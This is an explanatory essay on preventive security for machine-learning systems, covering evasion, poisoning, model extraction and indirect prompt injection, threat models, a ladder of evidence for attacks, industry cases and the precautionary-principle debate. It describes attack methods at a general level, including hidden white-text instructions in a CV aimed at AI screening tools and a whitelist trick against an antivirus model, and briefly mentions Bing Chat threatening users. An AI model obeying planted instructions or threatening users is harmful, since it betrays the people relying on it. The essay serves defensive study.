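# Preventive AI security against threats that have no documented attacks

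## Defences built before the attack, and the kinds of evidence for a threat

Machine-learning systems filter email, check identities, screen card payments and answer questions, so people who want to cheat these systems have a reason to look for inputs or data that make them fail. The field of adversarial machine learning studies these attacks and the defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of twenty years of this work, traces the field to studies in which researchers got spam past filters by slightly changing the wording and fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingerprints. The field grew quickly after 2014, once researchers had shown that changes too slight for a person to see could mislead the best image classifiers of the day.

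The literature is now very large. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, reported more than 2,300 papers from the previous six years. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), count more than 11,354 from 2021 to July 2024. The researcher Nicholas Carlini kept a public list of papers on a single type of attack. It had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*.

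Records of attackers using these methods are scarce. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from the kind of manipulated input on Carlini's list. The attackers they did find used simple tactics. Firms must still decide whether to pay for protection. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies in which only six were ready to assign staff to building models that resist attack. Developers of large language models face a similar decision about requests for help with a biological weapon, but there the first recorded case could be the disaster they are trying to prevent.

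### Two families of preventive measures

Preventive AI security consists of technical measures, in or around an AI system, meant to stop attacks or misuse before they happen. The term excludes clean-up after a breach and legal penalties for attackers. The measures fall into two groups, which differ mainly in whom they protect.

One family of defences makes the AI system itself harder to attack, to protect the people who run it or rely on it. It includes robust training, input filters and data checks. Robust training aims to produce a model that keeps giving correct answers when somebody manipulates its inputs. In its best-known form, adversarial training, developers generate manipulated inputs to attack their own model while they train it, then label each input correctly and add it to the training data. Input filters reject suspicious inputs to the running system before the model processes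 them. Data checks take place before training. Vassilev and colleagues describe a simple one, in which the developer leaves out any training example that lowers the model's accuracy when added.

The other family of defences stops people from misusing a capable model. The model does what its builders trained it to do, but for a user who intends to harm someone else. The standard tool is the safeguard classifier, a second model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. A chatbot with such a classifier would still explain to a student how vaccines work, but would not answer a request for steps to make a pathogen more contagious.

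The families overlap in safeguard classifiers. A safeguard classifier is itself a machine-learning model, so a person with a harmful request can look for a wording that gets past it. Vassilev and colleagues observe that developers' technical barriers to misuse have created a new surface for attacks that circumvent or disrupt those barriers. Anyone who installs a classifier against misuse therefore also has to make it robust.

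### Four types of attack

In evasion, the attacker changes an input so that a model misjudges it. For example, a spammer might write "fr3e m0ney" or pad a message with harmless words until the filter lets it through. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and the usual formal statement of the problem limits the size of the change. In Raff and colleagues' version, an attacker turns an input *x* into *A(x)*, subject to ‖*A(x)* − *x*‖ₚ ≤ ε, so that the model's answer *f(A(x))* differs from the correct answer *y*. For a photograph, the limit ε might allow only shifts in pixel values that nobody would notice. The limit makes the problem mathematically tractable, but a spammer has no reason to respect it, because he only cares whether the message arrives.

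Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with a model's training data so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. Suppose an email service trains its filter on the messages that users mark as spam. A group that keeps marking a competitor's newsletter as spam could teach the filter to hide it from everyone.

Model extraction, also called a distillation attack or model stealing, means copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them. For example, a start-up might send a million sentences to a rival's translation service and train its own translator on the replies. Vassilev and colleagues use "model extraction" more broadly, for any attack that reveals information about a model, including its internal design.

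Indirect prompt injection arose with language models that read other people's material. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that an AI system will read. For example, a job applicant could add a line to a CV in white type on a white background, telling any AI screening tool to recommend the candidate. The recruiter would not see the line, but the tool would receive it in the same stream of text as its genuine instructions and might follow it. Tekeste and colleagues describe a general shift in attacks from making tiny changes to pixels towards manipulating what a text means. Attackers have now used both indirect prompt injection and model extraction outside research.

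### What a threat model contains

Whether any of these attacks endangers a particular system depends on who might attack it. Security engineers state their assumptions about the attacker in a threat model, which *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) divides into the attacker's knowledge, capabilities and goal. The spammer's goal is to get his messages delivered. He is capable of wording them however he likes, and he may know only which of his test messages reached his own account. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020), which examined deployed systems with millions of users, would add the attacker's budget, which compares what he stands to gain with the resources he needs.

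Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Researchers very often assume the white-box case. White-box attacks make up 52% of the records in the dataset behind *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing the risk of attacks on AI models. Their share is about 55% for image and speech systems, while black-box attacks have a majority of about the same size in language and cybersecurity.

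Vassilev and colleagues study white-box attacks because they test a system against the worst possible adversary. That is a good reason to run the test, but it gives little guidance on which attackers the system will actually face. A company that uses machine learning to detect intruders on its network does not publish the detector's parameters. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of such detectors, the company does not build the detector for outsiders to query either.

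Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who build AI systems professionally to measure how closely research assumptions match practice. For each of the six types of attack they examined, some systems in the sample gave outsiders the access that the attack requires. But research tended to assume that attackers could alter a larger share of the training data, or send more queries, than these systems would allow. For example, an attacker who can alter only 1% of a company's data could not carry out most published poisoning attacks. Some published attacks need little altered data or few queries, though, so the researchers conclude that companies do need mitigations.

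### A ladder of evidence

Evidence for a threat can usefully be ranked in grades, each requiring more than the one below it.

1. The attack is conceivable: somebody can describe how it would work, but nobody has carried it through. An example is the poisoning of a commercial "deep research" product, an AI agent that searches the web in many steps and writes a report. An attacker could plant pages for the agent to find. The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) turned up no study that had tested such an attack from end to end on a commercial product.
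2. Researchers have shown the attack in a laboratory. Sharif and colleagues printed a pair of eyeglass frames with a pattern that led face-recognition models to miss the wearer or take him for someone else.
3. Researchers have shown the attack on a live product. One team trained a copy of the model in the email protection system of the security firm Proofpoint, studied the copy, and used what it learned to get past the real system.
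4. Someone with a real motive has attempted the attack in the wild, that is, outside research and against a system that people use. In the second half of 2020 the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face check, with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people, by users who wanted unemployment benefits under false pretences.
5. The attack has succeeded in the wild. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, and users fed it material until it produced racist tweets.
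6. Someone has measured the harm. According to US federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man wore various wigs to get fake driving licences through ID.me's face check, as part of an unemployment fraud worth US$2.5 million.

Rungs two and three contain demonstrations, which are attacks that researchers carry out to show what is possible. A documented attack requires a person with a real motive, a system in use, and a record detailed enough for others to check. Only the top three rungs can contain documented attacks, and even their figures have limits. The 80,000 attempts are only those that ID.me noticed, so we can't calculate a success rate from them. The US$2.5 million is the size of the whole fraud, and the share that depended on the wigs is unknown. There is no figure for Tay, only what Raff and colleagues describe as a significant backlash.

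Most research provides only the weaker kinds of evidence for a threat. Of the works that *Security of Deep Research Agents* covers, 55.9% test on simulated or offline material and 32.4% on the real web.

An attack method's place on the ladder does not carry over to other methods against the same target. Face recognition appears on three rungs above, with printed frames in the laboratory, masks and deepfakes among the attempts, and wigs in the fraud case. The wigs do not prove that criminals have started using the frames, and a model trained to withstand the printed pattern might not have stopped a man in a wig. Real attackers may also use a different method from the one researchers demonstrated on a product. For *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), researchers attacked a malware detector in use with the help of gradients, calculations that indicate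 which small change to an input will shift the model's answer most. They acknowledge the view that real attackers don't use gradients, and assume that such attackers would follow much the same strategy with random changes instead. That assumption may be right, but their experiment does not test it.

Published accounts often mix these kinds of evidence. In their introduction, Vassilev and colleagues list people in glasses "misidentified in high-security settings" among well-known cases, but one of the works they cite for the list is the laboratory study with the printed frames. They are careful later, under the heading of evasion in the real world, where they describe the Proofpoint attack and a similar one on the malware detector of the firm Cylance and state that neither led to attacks in the wild. The US research organisation MITRE runs ATLAS, a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI systems.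 MITRE (2024) describes a batch of new case studies in it as coming from real attacks or from realistic red-team exercises, in which hired or in-house testers play the attacker. A defender who counted these case studies to judge the danger would be counting demonstrations together with real attacks. MITRE has since added a filter for the maturity of a technique, which it presents as a way to tell emerging threats from mature ones (MITRE, 2026).

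### Possible, attempted, worth defending against

The ladder helps separate three questions that writers on AI security often treat as one: whether an attack is possible, whether anyone is attempting it, and whether a given defence is worth having.

Demonstrations show whether an attack is possible under a particular threat model. An attack that works for someone who has access to the AI model's parameters may be impossible for someone who doesn't.

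Only records from systems in use can show whether anyone is attempting the attack, and laboratory work cannot replace them. Apruzzese and colleagues asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)." Thousands of papers showing that gradient-based attacks work had not brought them closer to a proof.

The value of a defence also depends on how frequent the attacks are, how much harm a successful one does, how much of the attack the defence stops, and what the defence costs to build and run. Even frequent attacks do not justify a defence that fails. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences. A defence against an attack that nobody has yet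 tried may still be sensible if it costs almost nothing, or if one successful attack would be catastrophic.

Research has supplied little of the information needed for such a judgement. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Three of the papers gave a cost in money, and none of the cost measurements included human labour.

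*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* addresses all three questions for intrusion detectors. It argues that attackers lack the access that gradient methods require, that there is no concrete evidence that any intruder has used them, and that most defences against them are expensive for a low return. Each claim has its own support, and the conclusion applies only to costly defences against one method in one kind of system. It leaves open whether a company using such a detector should check its training data.

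There are three positions on what a defender should do when an attack is possible but none has been recorded. Some would spend money only on defences against documented attacks and leave other threats to researchers until an attack is documented. Others would act early, because they consider a credible demonstration reason enough for a defence when the first successful attack could do severe or irreversible harm. A third group, including Raff and colleagues, would scale the defence to expected loss. They multiply the probability of an attack by the damage it would do, and accept a defence only if it costs less than the loss it prevents.

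## The case for waiting until attacks are documented

The argument for waiting is that a security team has limited staff and money, so it should start with the attacks that do the most damage. Attackers have limits too, and they choose whichever method gets them what they want and takes the least time and money. In the attacks recorded so far, simple methods have usually been enough. Defending against an elaborate method therefore takes staff and money away from defending against attacks that are already happening. On this view, the team should leave the elaborate method to researchers until somebody documents an attack that uses it.

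The best evidence for the strict version of this argument comes from researchers who state it less strictly. Apruzzese and colleagues ask defenders to compare costs before building anything, and Raff and colleagues name organisations that should act early.

### Why attackers would prefer simple methods

In July 2022 an employee of the security firm Sophos wrote on Twitter that adversarial examples were not the firm's primary concern. In a discussion quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues, Konstantin Berlin, the firm's head of AI, explained that the expense for a criminal lies in engineering a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common, not in computing the adversarial example. He also asked why a defender would prioritize adversarial examples when many attacks that were more common already got past detection.

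Raff and colleagues give examples of the same calculation. Someone who wants to change a patient's cancer diagnosis could alter a scan so that a diagnostic model misreads it. That would take considerable skill and access to the hospital's systems, and someone with that access could simply alter the medical record. A malware author can get past modern antivirus products without machine learning by using "packing", an easily available way of disguising a program's contents.

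Elaborate attacks may also work less well than the research suggests. Papers on black-box attacks against image classifiers report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (Wu et al., 2025) tested attacks directly on commercial cloud services instead of local models. It found them less effective than earlier papers had claimed, and traced the difference to common mistakes in how researchers measure efficiency. Raff and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of the model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. A 33% success rate is still useful to a spammer, who can send the message again, but poor for someone who gets only one try at a face check.

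This premise describes prices at one moment, and they can change. Berlin's expensive part is largely a fixed cost, because once somebody has built the tool, others can copy or buy it, as malware authors now do with packing software. Raff and colleagues accept the point. They write that if a company improves only its ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually take the least effort, so robustness belongs at least on the company's long-term plan. The economic argument thus justifies delay only while the simple methods keep working, and somebody has to keep checking whether they do. A team that relies on documented attacks to check will learn that attackers have switched methods only after one has done so.

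### Three cases from industry

The authors of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* include staff of Meta, Norton and the AI security firm Robust Intelligence, which helped them to describe systems that outsiders rarely see. Their first case is the spam detection at Facebook. A typical research paper on evading such a detector assumes a single model that reads a post and returns a verdict, and an attacker who can try as often as he likes. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers instead:

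- The automation layer looks for scripts and bots, and so stops anyone who sends many test posts in a short time.
- The access layer checks how the account got permission to post, because most abuse comes from fake or hijacked accounts.
- The activity layer looks at behaviour, such as how fast an account acts and how it interacts with other users.
- The application layer examines the content itself, often with the deep learning models that researchers like to attack.

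A spammer with a perfectly disguised image has solved only the last of these problems. If Facebook blocks him, he usually cannot tell which layer caught him. The system may ban him, remove the post, show him a puzzle or do nothing for a while, and its response to the same post can vary. The case offers good reasons why an adversarial image would rarely be enough on its own, but it has no figures on what spammers actually tried.

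The second case does involve attacks. A security company gave the researchers data from its detector for phishing pages, which are fake login pages that imitate a known brand. The detector combines several image classifiers and sends pages it can't classify with confidence to human analysts. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of pages, of which 9,174 fell into this uncertain group. Two of the researchers manually reviewed 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that could be adversarial examples, then studied those closely.

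The phishers used simple tactics. They changed the style of the company name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20, left out the company name on 16 and left out the logo on 13. Some pages combined several of these tactics. Phishers have used such methods against text-recognition software for decades.

It is extremely hard to tell from a finished page whether its maker computed a change with gradients or guessed it, and Apruzzese and colleagues note that the only sure way to find out would be to ask the attacker. They conclude that gradients are unlikely because the simple tactics worked, so an attacker would have had no reason to use a method that took more effort. This inference is hardly needed for a missing logo. For a blurred logo, though, the researchers interpret the evidence by assuming that attackers choose low-effort methods, so these pages provide little independent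 support for that assumption.

The sample is also incomplete because it contains only pages that made the detector uncertain. The most successful attacks, which would lead the detector to a confident wrong answer, would not have reached the analysts.

Waiting for documented attacks also works only if investigators can tell a computed change from a guessed one. If experts examining a page cannot say how the attacker made it, gradient-based attacks could take place without anyone documenting them as such. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore call for new forensic techniques. Until those exist, defenders may be waiting for documentation that nobody knows how to produce.

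The third case is about how much effort an attack takes. In a 2021 competition, contestants had six weeks to alter ten phishing pages so that they still looked the same but got past seven detectors. Queries to the detectors counted against them. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Researchers often measure effort by the number of queries, and by that measure the winners' attack took the least. But the winners were two scientists from the security firm Kaspersky who submitted their last page on day 42, while the contestant in third place, working alone, finished on day 12. The winners had waited to see how others did, so 42 days overstates their work. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, both teams relied only on their expert knowledge.

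This result fits the argument for waiting less well than the other two. The Kaspersky team first planned to build a copy of the detector, a standard method in the research literature, but dropped the idea because it required too many queries under the contest rules. The fourth-place team probably automated its attack and spent little human effort on it. Queries are often free for a criminal but labor is not, so the fourth team's method may be cheaper where a system allows unlimited queries. Which method counts as simple therefore depends partly on how the defender has set up the system.

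### What the research covers, and how the claim spread

Apruzzese and colleagues also asked whether published research would help a company defend itself against attackers like these. They reviewed 88 papers, selected from 1,549 conference papers. Of the 88, 72% concentrated on attacks, 89% considered only deep learning, and 63% ran their tests on images. Only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion. One in five tested a real system, and 27% did not mention economics.

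Apruzzese and colleagues stress that each paper is legitimate by itself, and they welcome the growing number that give the attacker limited knowledge or few queries. They object that the literature as a whole leaves out much of what a security team needs. Their review weakens one common argument for early defence, that thousands of papers must point to a serious danger. The size of the literature reflects what researchers can study conveniently, such as images and neural networks. For the same reason, the review cannot show that the danger is small.

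Later researchers have repeated the claim about real attackers. Mohamed elShehaby and Ashraf Matrawy of Carleton University applied it to network intrusion detection in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), reporting that Apruzzese and colleagues had been unable to identify an attacker who computes gradients. They repeated it in a May 2026 draft, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, again citing Apruzzese and colleagues. All three statements of the claim, from 2022, 2023 and 2026, rest on the same search of an incident database and the same month of data from a phishing detector, neither of which had much to do with network intrusion.

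In new experiments for the 2026 draft, ElShehaby and Matrawy tested about 2,200 configurations of neural networks for intrusion detection and gave the attacker full knowledge of each model. They found that networks were harder to fool if they had fewer layers, a moderate number of input features (about 30 of the 123 available) and the common ReLU activation function. With the largest changes to the input, attacks on such a network succeeded less than 30% of the time, while attacks on deeper ReLU networks that used all the features succeeded more than half the time, even after adversarial training. The small network also trained in about eight seconds.

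ElShehaby and Matrawy conclude that a good basic design can replace a resource-intensive defence, but there are two reasons for caution. They compared a small network without adversarial training to large networks with it, so the experiment does not show what the training would add to a small network. They also attribute ReLU's advantage to gradient masking, in which the attacker's algorithm gets too little information from the model to find a harmful change, although such changes may exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defeated seven of nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference with techniques designed to get around this effect.

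Even so, the draft points out that the budget argument for waiting applies only to defences that require substantial resources. If a simpler design gives some protection and also saves training time, it takes no resources from other defences, so a company has no reason to postpone it.

The repeated phrase about gradients also covers less than a defender needs to know. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), whose attack on a production malware detector appeared in the previous section, worked on Gmail, where a machine-learning model identifies the type of each attached file. They assume that random changes can replace gradients. If so, a file made with random changes could deceive the model just as well. Attackers might therefore be finding the same weaknesses by trial and error even if the record contained no gradient computations.

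### Eight supposedly real-world cases

Some publications report real-world attacks on machine learning, and a defender who is waiting for documented attacks needs to know whether these count. Raff and colleagues reviewed eight such cases. They called an attack real-world if it happened in a non-academic setting, to a business, government or other organisation that did not want it, and the attacker intended harm. Most of their cases came from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, and they added some well-known papers that advertised a "practical" or "real-world" attack.

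They then listed six reasons why a case might pose less risk than its label suggests. The attacker may have had an easier way to the same goal, or the attack may not have achieved anything a real attacker wants. Existing techniques outside machine learning may largely prevent the attack. It may have happened only in an academic test with prepared data, or academics may have carried it out under realistic conditions but without malice. Outsiders may have found the weakness and reported it to the company, without any confirmed criminal use.

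| Case | What happened | Why the reviewers discounted it |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | Outsiders disguised malware with strings from the product's list of harmless software | Reported to the company, no confirmed criminal use |
| Machine translation | Researchers trained a copy of a service on its answers | Academic, no malice, little use to a real attacker |
| Face-recognition firm | A badly configured web service exposed training data and code | Reported to the company, no confirmed criminal use |
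| Patch on a hat | A printed pattern stopped face recognition from working on the wearer | Academic, easier alternatives, little use to a real attacker |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Outsiders built a copy of the model and used it to get past the original | Reported to the company, little use to a real attacker |
| Chinese tax office | Fraudsters passed a face check with stolen photos and deepfakes | Existing techniques would largely have prevented it |
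| Bing search results | Google presented evidence that Microsoft was copying its results | No reason listed, and no remedy needed |
| Speaker verification | A sound played during speech made a system accept the wrong person | Academic, existing techniques, little use to a real attacker |

The Cylance case shows how close a demonstration can come to a usable attack. The company's antivirus product combined a machine-learning detector with a whitelist that prevented false alarms about harmless programs. Outsiders worked out the whitelist from the product and inserted pieces of it into malicious files, which the detector then rated as harmless. Raff and colleagues see a clear motive and opportunity for criminals, since antivirus companies sell their products to anyone. They also consider a robust model one of the few workable remedies, and report that it was part of the company's response. Researchers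 had described the same trick against spam filters in 2005, under the name of "good word" attacks. Under a strict policy of waiting, Cylance would have done nothing about it until a criminal used it.

In the fraud against the Chinese tax office, attackers defeated the face recognition that the office used to validate invoices for payment. They stole photographs of other people, used deepfakes to make the faces respond as a live person would, and invoiced the government under the stolen identities, obtaining $77 million. Raff and colleagues recommend fingerprints, or in-person registration followed by a cryptographic key, as better protection than a more robust face-recognition model.

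That may be sound advice, but the case meets both of their criteria for a real-world attack, and it has a measured loss. The availability of a better remedy doesn't make the attack less real. The six reasons mix two questions, whether an attack has happened and whether a robust model is the best answer to it. The review gives strong evidence on the second question, because in most of the eight cases a company had cheaper options than a robust model. It is less informative on the first question than the label "not real-world" suggests.

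The choice of cases limits the review further. Raff and colleagues left out attacks carried out by human effort alone, such as the one on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, so the list excludes some of the simple attacks that proponents of waiting regard as the real danger. They could also review only public cases. The review was published in 2025, but a preprint from June 2023 already describes the case studies. None of the eight cases involves hidden instructions for a language model.

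Raff and colleagues do recommend robust models in some circumstances. They found that such models helped most when an earlier breach had given attackers the company's data or when the company shipped its model to users who could take it apart. They also say that governments should act early because they face other states with enormous resources, as should banks and other financial institutions, because the rewards for attacking them are high, and commercially successful suppliers whose models run inside other companies' products. They advise high-risk organisations to list the plausible attacks on each of their models first, then make the most exposed models robust, or change their procedures where that is cheaper.

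The exceptions depend on a threat model, which describes what an attacker could reach and would gain, rather than on a documented attack. The cheap measures that they recommend more widely do not require a documented attack either. They found no example of poisoning by an attacker with limited knowledge of the system, yet they suggest that companies digitally sign each training example and its label so that later tampering can be detected. They object specifically to robust models, whose costs they weigh against the expected losses from attacks, and not to preventive security as a whole.

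### Defences that no evidence can remove

The arguments so far concern which defence to adopt first. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research raised a different worry in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016). He argued that the usual justifications for security measures cannot be proven wrong, so defenders keep adding measures and have no way to remove them. He was writing about computer security in general and did not discuss machine learning.

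Herley begins by pointing out that a thief who guesses the password to a bank account shows that it was unsafe, but nobody can ever observe that a password is safe, because a thief may guess it tomorrow. He mentions that he had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, and even that does not prove the password safe.

A security rule may state that a property is necessary, for example that a safe password must contain a special character. To refute this, a critic would have to produce a safe password without a special character. Nobody can do that, because nobody can observe that a password is safe. The reverse claim, that every password with a special character is safe, is easy to refute, because a thief only has to guess one such password.

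As a result, security measures accumulate. A new attack, or speculation about one, can show that the existing measures are insufficient and justify adding another, but no observation can show that a measure was unnecessary. A weaker claim, such as "security improves if you change your password regularly", is also hard to disprove. If people who follow this advice suffer as many break-ins as people who don't, its supporters can still argue that it may be a second line of defence, like lifeboats, which help passengers only if the ship sinks. They can also argue that attackers may be using another route for now, or that the attack may be so rare that a fair comparison would need millions of users over several years.

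The standard advice on passwords is to make them long and complex, use a different one for each account, never write them down and change them regularly. Herley found no organisation that supported this advice with evidence of better outcomes or with a testable claim. Following all of it is impossible, since somebody with 100 accounts and a different random password of moderate strength (40 bits) for each would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of π. The rules are also not ranked by importance, and Herley cites a survey of 231 security experts who disagreed widely about which advice matters most. Most users seem to ignore the rules.

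The claim that a company is insecure without a robust AI model has the same form as the claim about special characters, and a laboratory demonstration is enough to get a defence adopted. Advocates of waiting can therefore also argue that if no later evidence can justify removing a defence, the evidence for adopting it should be strong. Requiring a documented attack is a much stricter standard than requiring one that somebody can imagine.

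A defender can escape the ratchet without waiting, however, by asking what losses a defence prevents instead of claiming that it is necessary. Herley accepts claims about prevented losses if their supporters state the conditions under which the defence should make a visible difference. For example, an email provider could run a more robust spam filter on half of its accounts for three months and count the spam that arrives in each half. If there is no difference, the provider can drop the filter as not worth keeping, without having to prove that it could never be useful.

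Before the first attack there are no losses to count, so a defence has to be tested another way. Hired testers can attack the system with and without the defence to measure how much of the attack it stops, but this does not show how likely the attack is. A prediction that the attack will come can be proved wrong only if it includes a date. In 2020 the consultancy Gartner forecast that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. When Apruzzese and colleagues searched the more than 1,600 reports in the AI Incident Database in August 2022, they found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". The database does not cover cyberattacks in general, so the search does not directly test Gartner's figure, but the results do not support it.

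A company could set a date for each preventive measure and review the measure if no attack has appeared by then. That would work reasonably well for a spam filter, where attacks are frequent and each one does little damage. It would work badly for a defence against a rare disaster, because both its supporters and its critics would expect several years without an incident.

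## The case for defending before the first documented attack

Suppose researchers show that a few stray characters in a doctor's note can make a hospital's prescribing software recommend ten times the right dose of a drug, but nobody has ever done this to a real patient. Advocates of early defense argue that the researchers have already proved the weakness, and only a willing attacker is missing. The supplier may need months to design a fix, test it and install it in every hospital, while an attacker could start tomorrow. If the hospital waits for a documented attack, the first victims will be unprotected, and compensation can't help a patient who dies of an overdose.

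An attack has to happen before anyone can document it, so defenders who wait for documentation act too late for the first victims. How much this matters depends on what those victims lose. When a spammer finds a new trick, recipients lose a few seconds deleting the messages and the provider can update its filter, so waiting does little harm. The harm is much greater where a single attack could kill people or where a fix takes years.

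The other steps have limits too. A demonstration proves a weakness only for attackers with the same access as the researchers. An early defence can also guard against the wrong method, because its designers have to guess which one an attacker will choose. The argument therefore needs a rule for deciding which threats are serious and credible enough to justify acting early.

### The precautionary principle

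The best-known rule of this kind is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments agreed on in 1992. When there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation. Applied to AI security, the principle would bar the hospital from putting off a cost-effective fix merely because nobody has recorded an attack.

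This is a weak version of the principle, because it removes only one excuse for waiting. The hospital could still refuse a fix that doesn't work or costs too much, and a company facing only minor harm could wait indefinitely. The "cost-effective" condition is also hard to apply. To judge whether a fix is worth its price, the hospital needs some idea of how likely the attack is, but it has no record of past attacks from which to estimate this.

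Strong versions of the precautionary principle, as the legal scholar Sunstein describes them in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), put the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk and require regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. According to the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, the strong version also covers harms that are neither serious nor irreversible. Under such a rule, a developer would have to show that a new model was safe from misuse before releasing it. Herley's argument about passwords implies that the developer could never show this.

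Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option creates some risk, including regulation and doing nothing, so a rule against taking risks forbids all of them. For example, a safeguard classifier that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens may also block a doctor treating an infected patient. The strong version would forbid the developer from either running the classifier or leaving it out.

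Defenders of the principle reply that this paralysis comes from a badly specified rule. If any imaginable harm counts, opponents of a defence can always imagine one that the defence might cause. A precautionary rule therefore has to state how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence for it must be, and what measure to take.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed such a limit in 2006, called the Core Precautionary Principle. He would apply it when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, could hardly accept the worst outcome, and would give up little they care about by being cautious. The feared outcome must also be realistic. When all four conditions hold, he recommends maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad.

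Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, answers Sunstein more directly. He applies the same test to a precaution's harms as to the threat it is meant to prevent. If the developer acts on credible evidence of a mass-casualty attack, only credible evidence that the classifier would cause comparable harm could rule it out. Blocking a doctor's question does harm, but not on that scale. Among the precautions that pass, Steel prefers those that do less harm, so the developer should look for a classifier that blocks as few doctors as possible.

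These replies answer Sunstein's objection by giving up most of the principle's scope, and they have not ended the dispute. *There is no core to precaution*, a response to Gardiner, argues that several precautionary practices in navigation are closer to people's intuitions than his rule, and that no single formula could capture them. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, defend the principle but report a common complaint that its current wordings are too vague to guide decisions. Stewart (2025), in *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability*, discusses a mathematical argument by Martin Peterson against precise versions of the principle. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), an essay on regulating when nobody can assign probabilities, Sunstein warned readers that his closing paragraphs might amount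 to a "(mildly desperate) request for help".

A security team can still use the limited version to decide which threats justify early defense. Most attacks on spam filters don't meet its harm condition, so the team can treat them as an ordinary budget question. An attack that someone has described but never carried out would probably not meet the evidence condition. A demonstration on a live product would usually meet it, and the team would then have to ask how much damage a real attacker could do with the same attack.

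### Whether a high standard of evidence neglects some risks

Sunstein examines what goes wrong when regulators act on too little evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examines the opposite problem, in which regulators demand too much evidence before acting. The paper responds to politicians and researchers who had called for "evidence-based" AI policy. For example, California Governor Gavin Newsom and several members of Congress had opposed a state AI bill, arguing that nobody had observed the harms it was meant to prevent.

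Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but they argue that the evidence now available is a biased sample, so rules that rely on it will systematically neglect certain risks. One source of bias is that companies choose what to disclose. After users found in early 2023 that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, Microsoft dealt with the problem but never published a report on the cause. Another source is that some harms are harder to measure. Researchers can easily spot a language model's openly hostile statements about a group of people, but models trained to avoid such statements still show subtler biases in the words they associate with different groups.

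The space shuttle *Challenger* is an example of unprecedented harm. It had made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986. Engineers had evidence of danger short of a disaster, but the successful flights helped lead them to neglect safety warnings. This supports early defence because a security team that has seen a demonstration but no attack is in much the same position.

Research on attacks, however, is biased in the other direction. Most of the papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed concentrated on attacks, and researchers can publish a demonstration that something can go wrong. There is therefore plenty of evidence that attacks are possible. Evidence about what attackers actually do depends on companies that may prefer not to disclose it, and this is the kind of evidence on which Casper and colleagues are most convincing.

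Their remedy is also more modest than their criticism might suggest. They separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a duty to print nutrition facts is procedural. They concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing knowledge. They list fifteen goals for process regulation, including incident reporting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, similarly calls for reporting from the leading developers.

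A legal duty to report attempted attacks is clearly a process rule, while a legal duty to block certain requests is closer to a substantive rule because it restricts what the developer can offer users. By Casper and colleagues' standard, thin evidence could be a reason to delay compulsory defences while the reports come in. Their argument is not a reason for a company to delay a defence it chooses to install.

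### Tobacco, oil and the ozone layer

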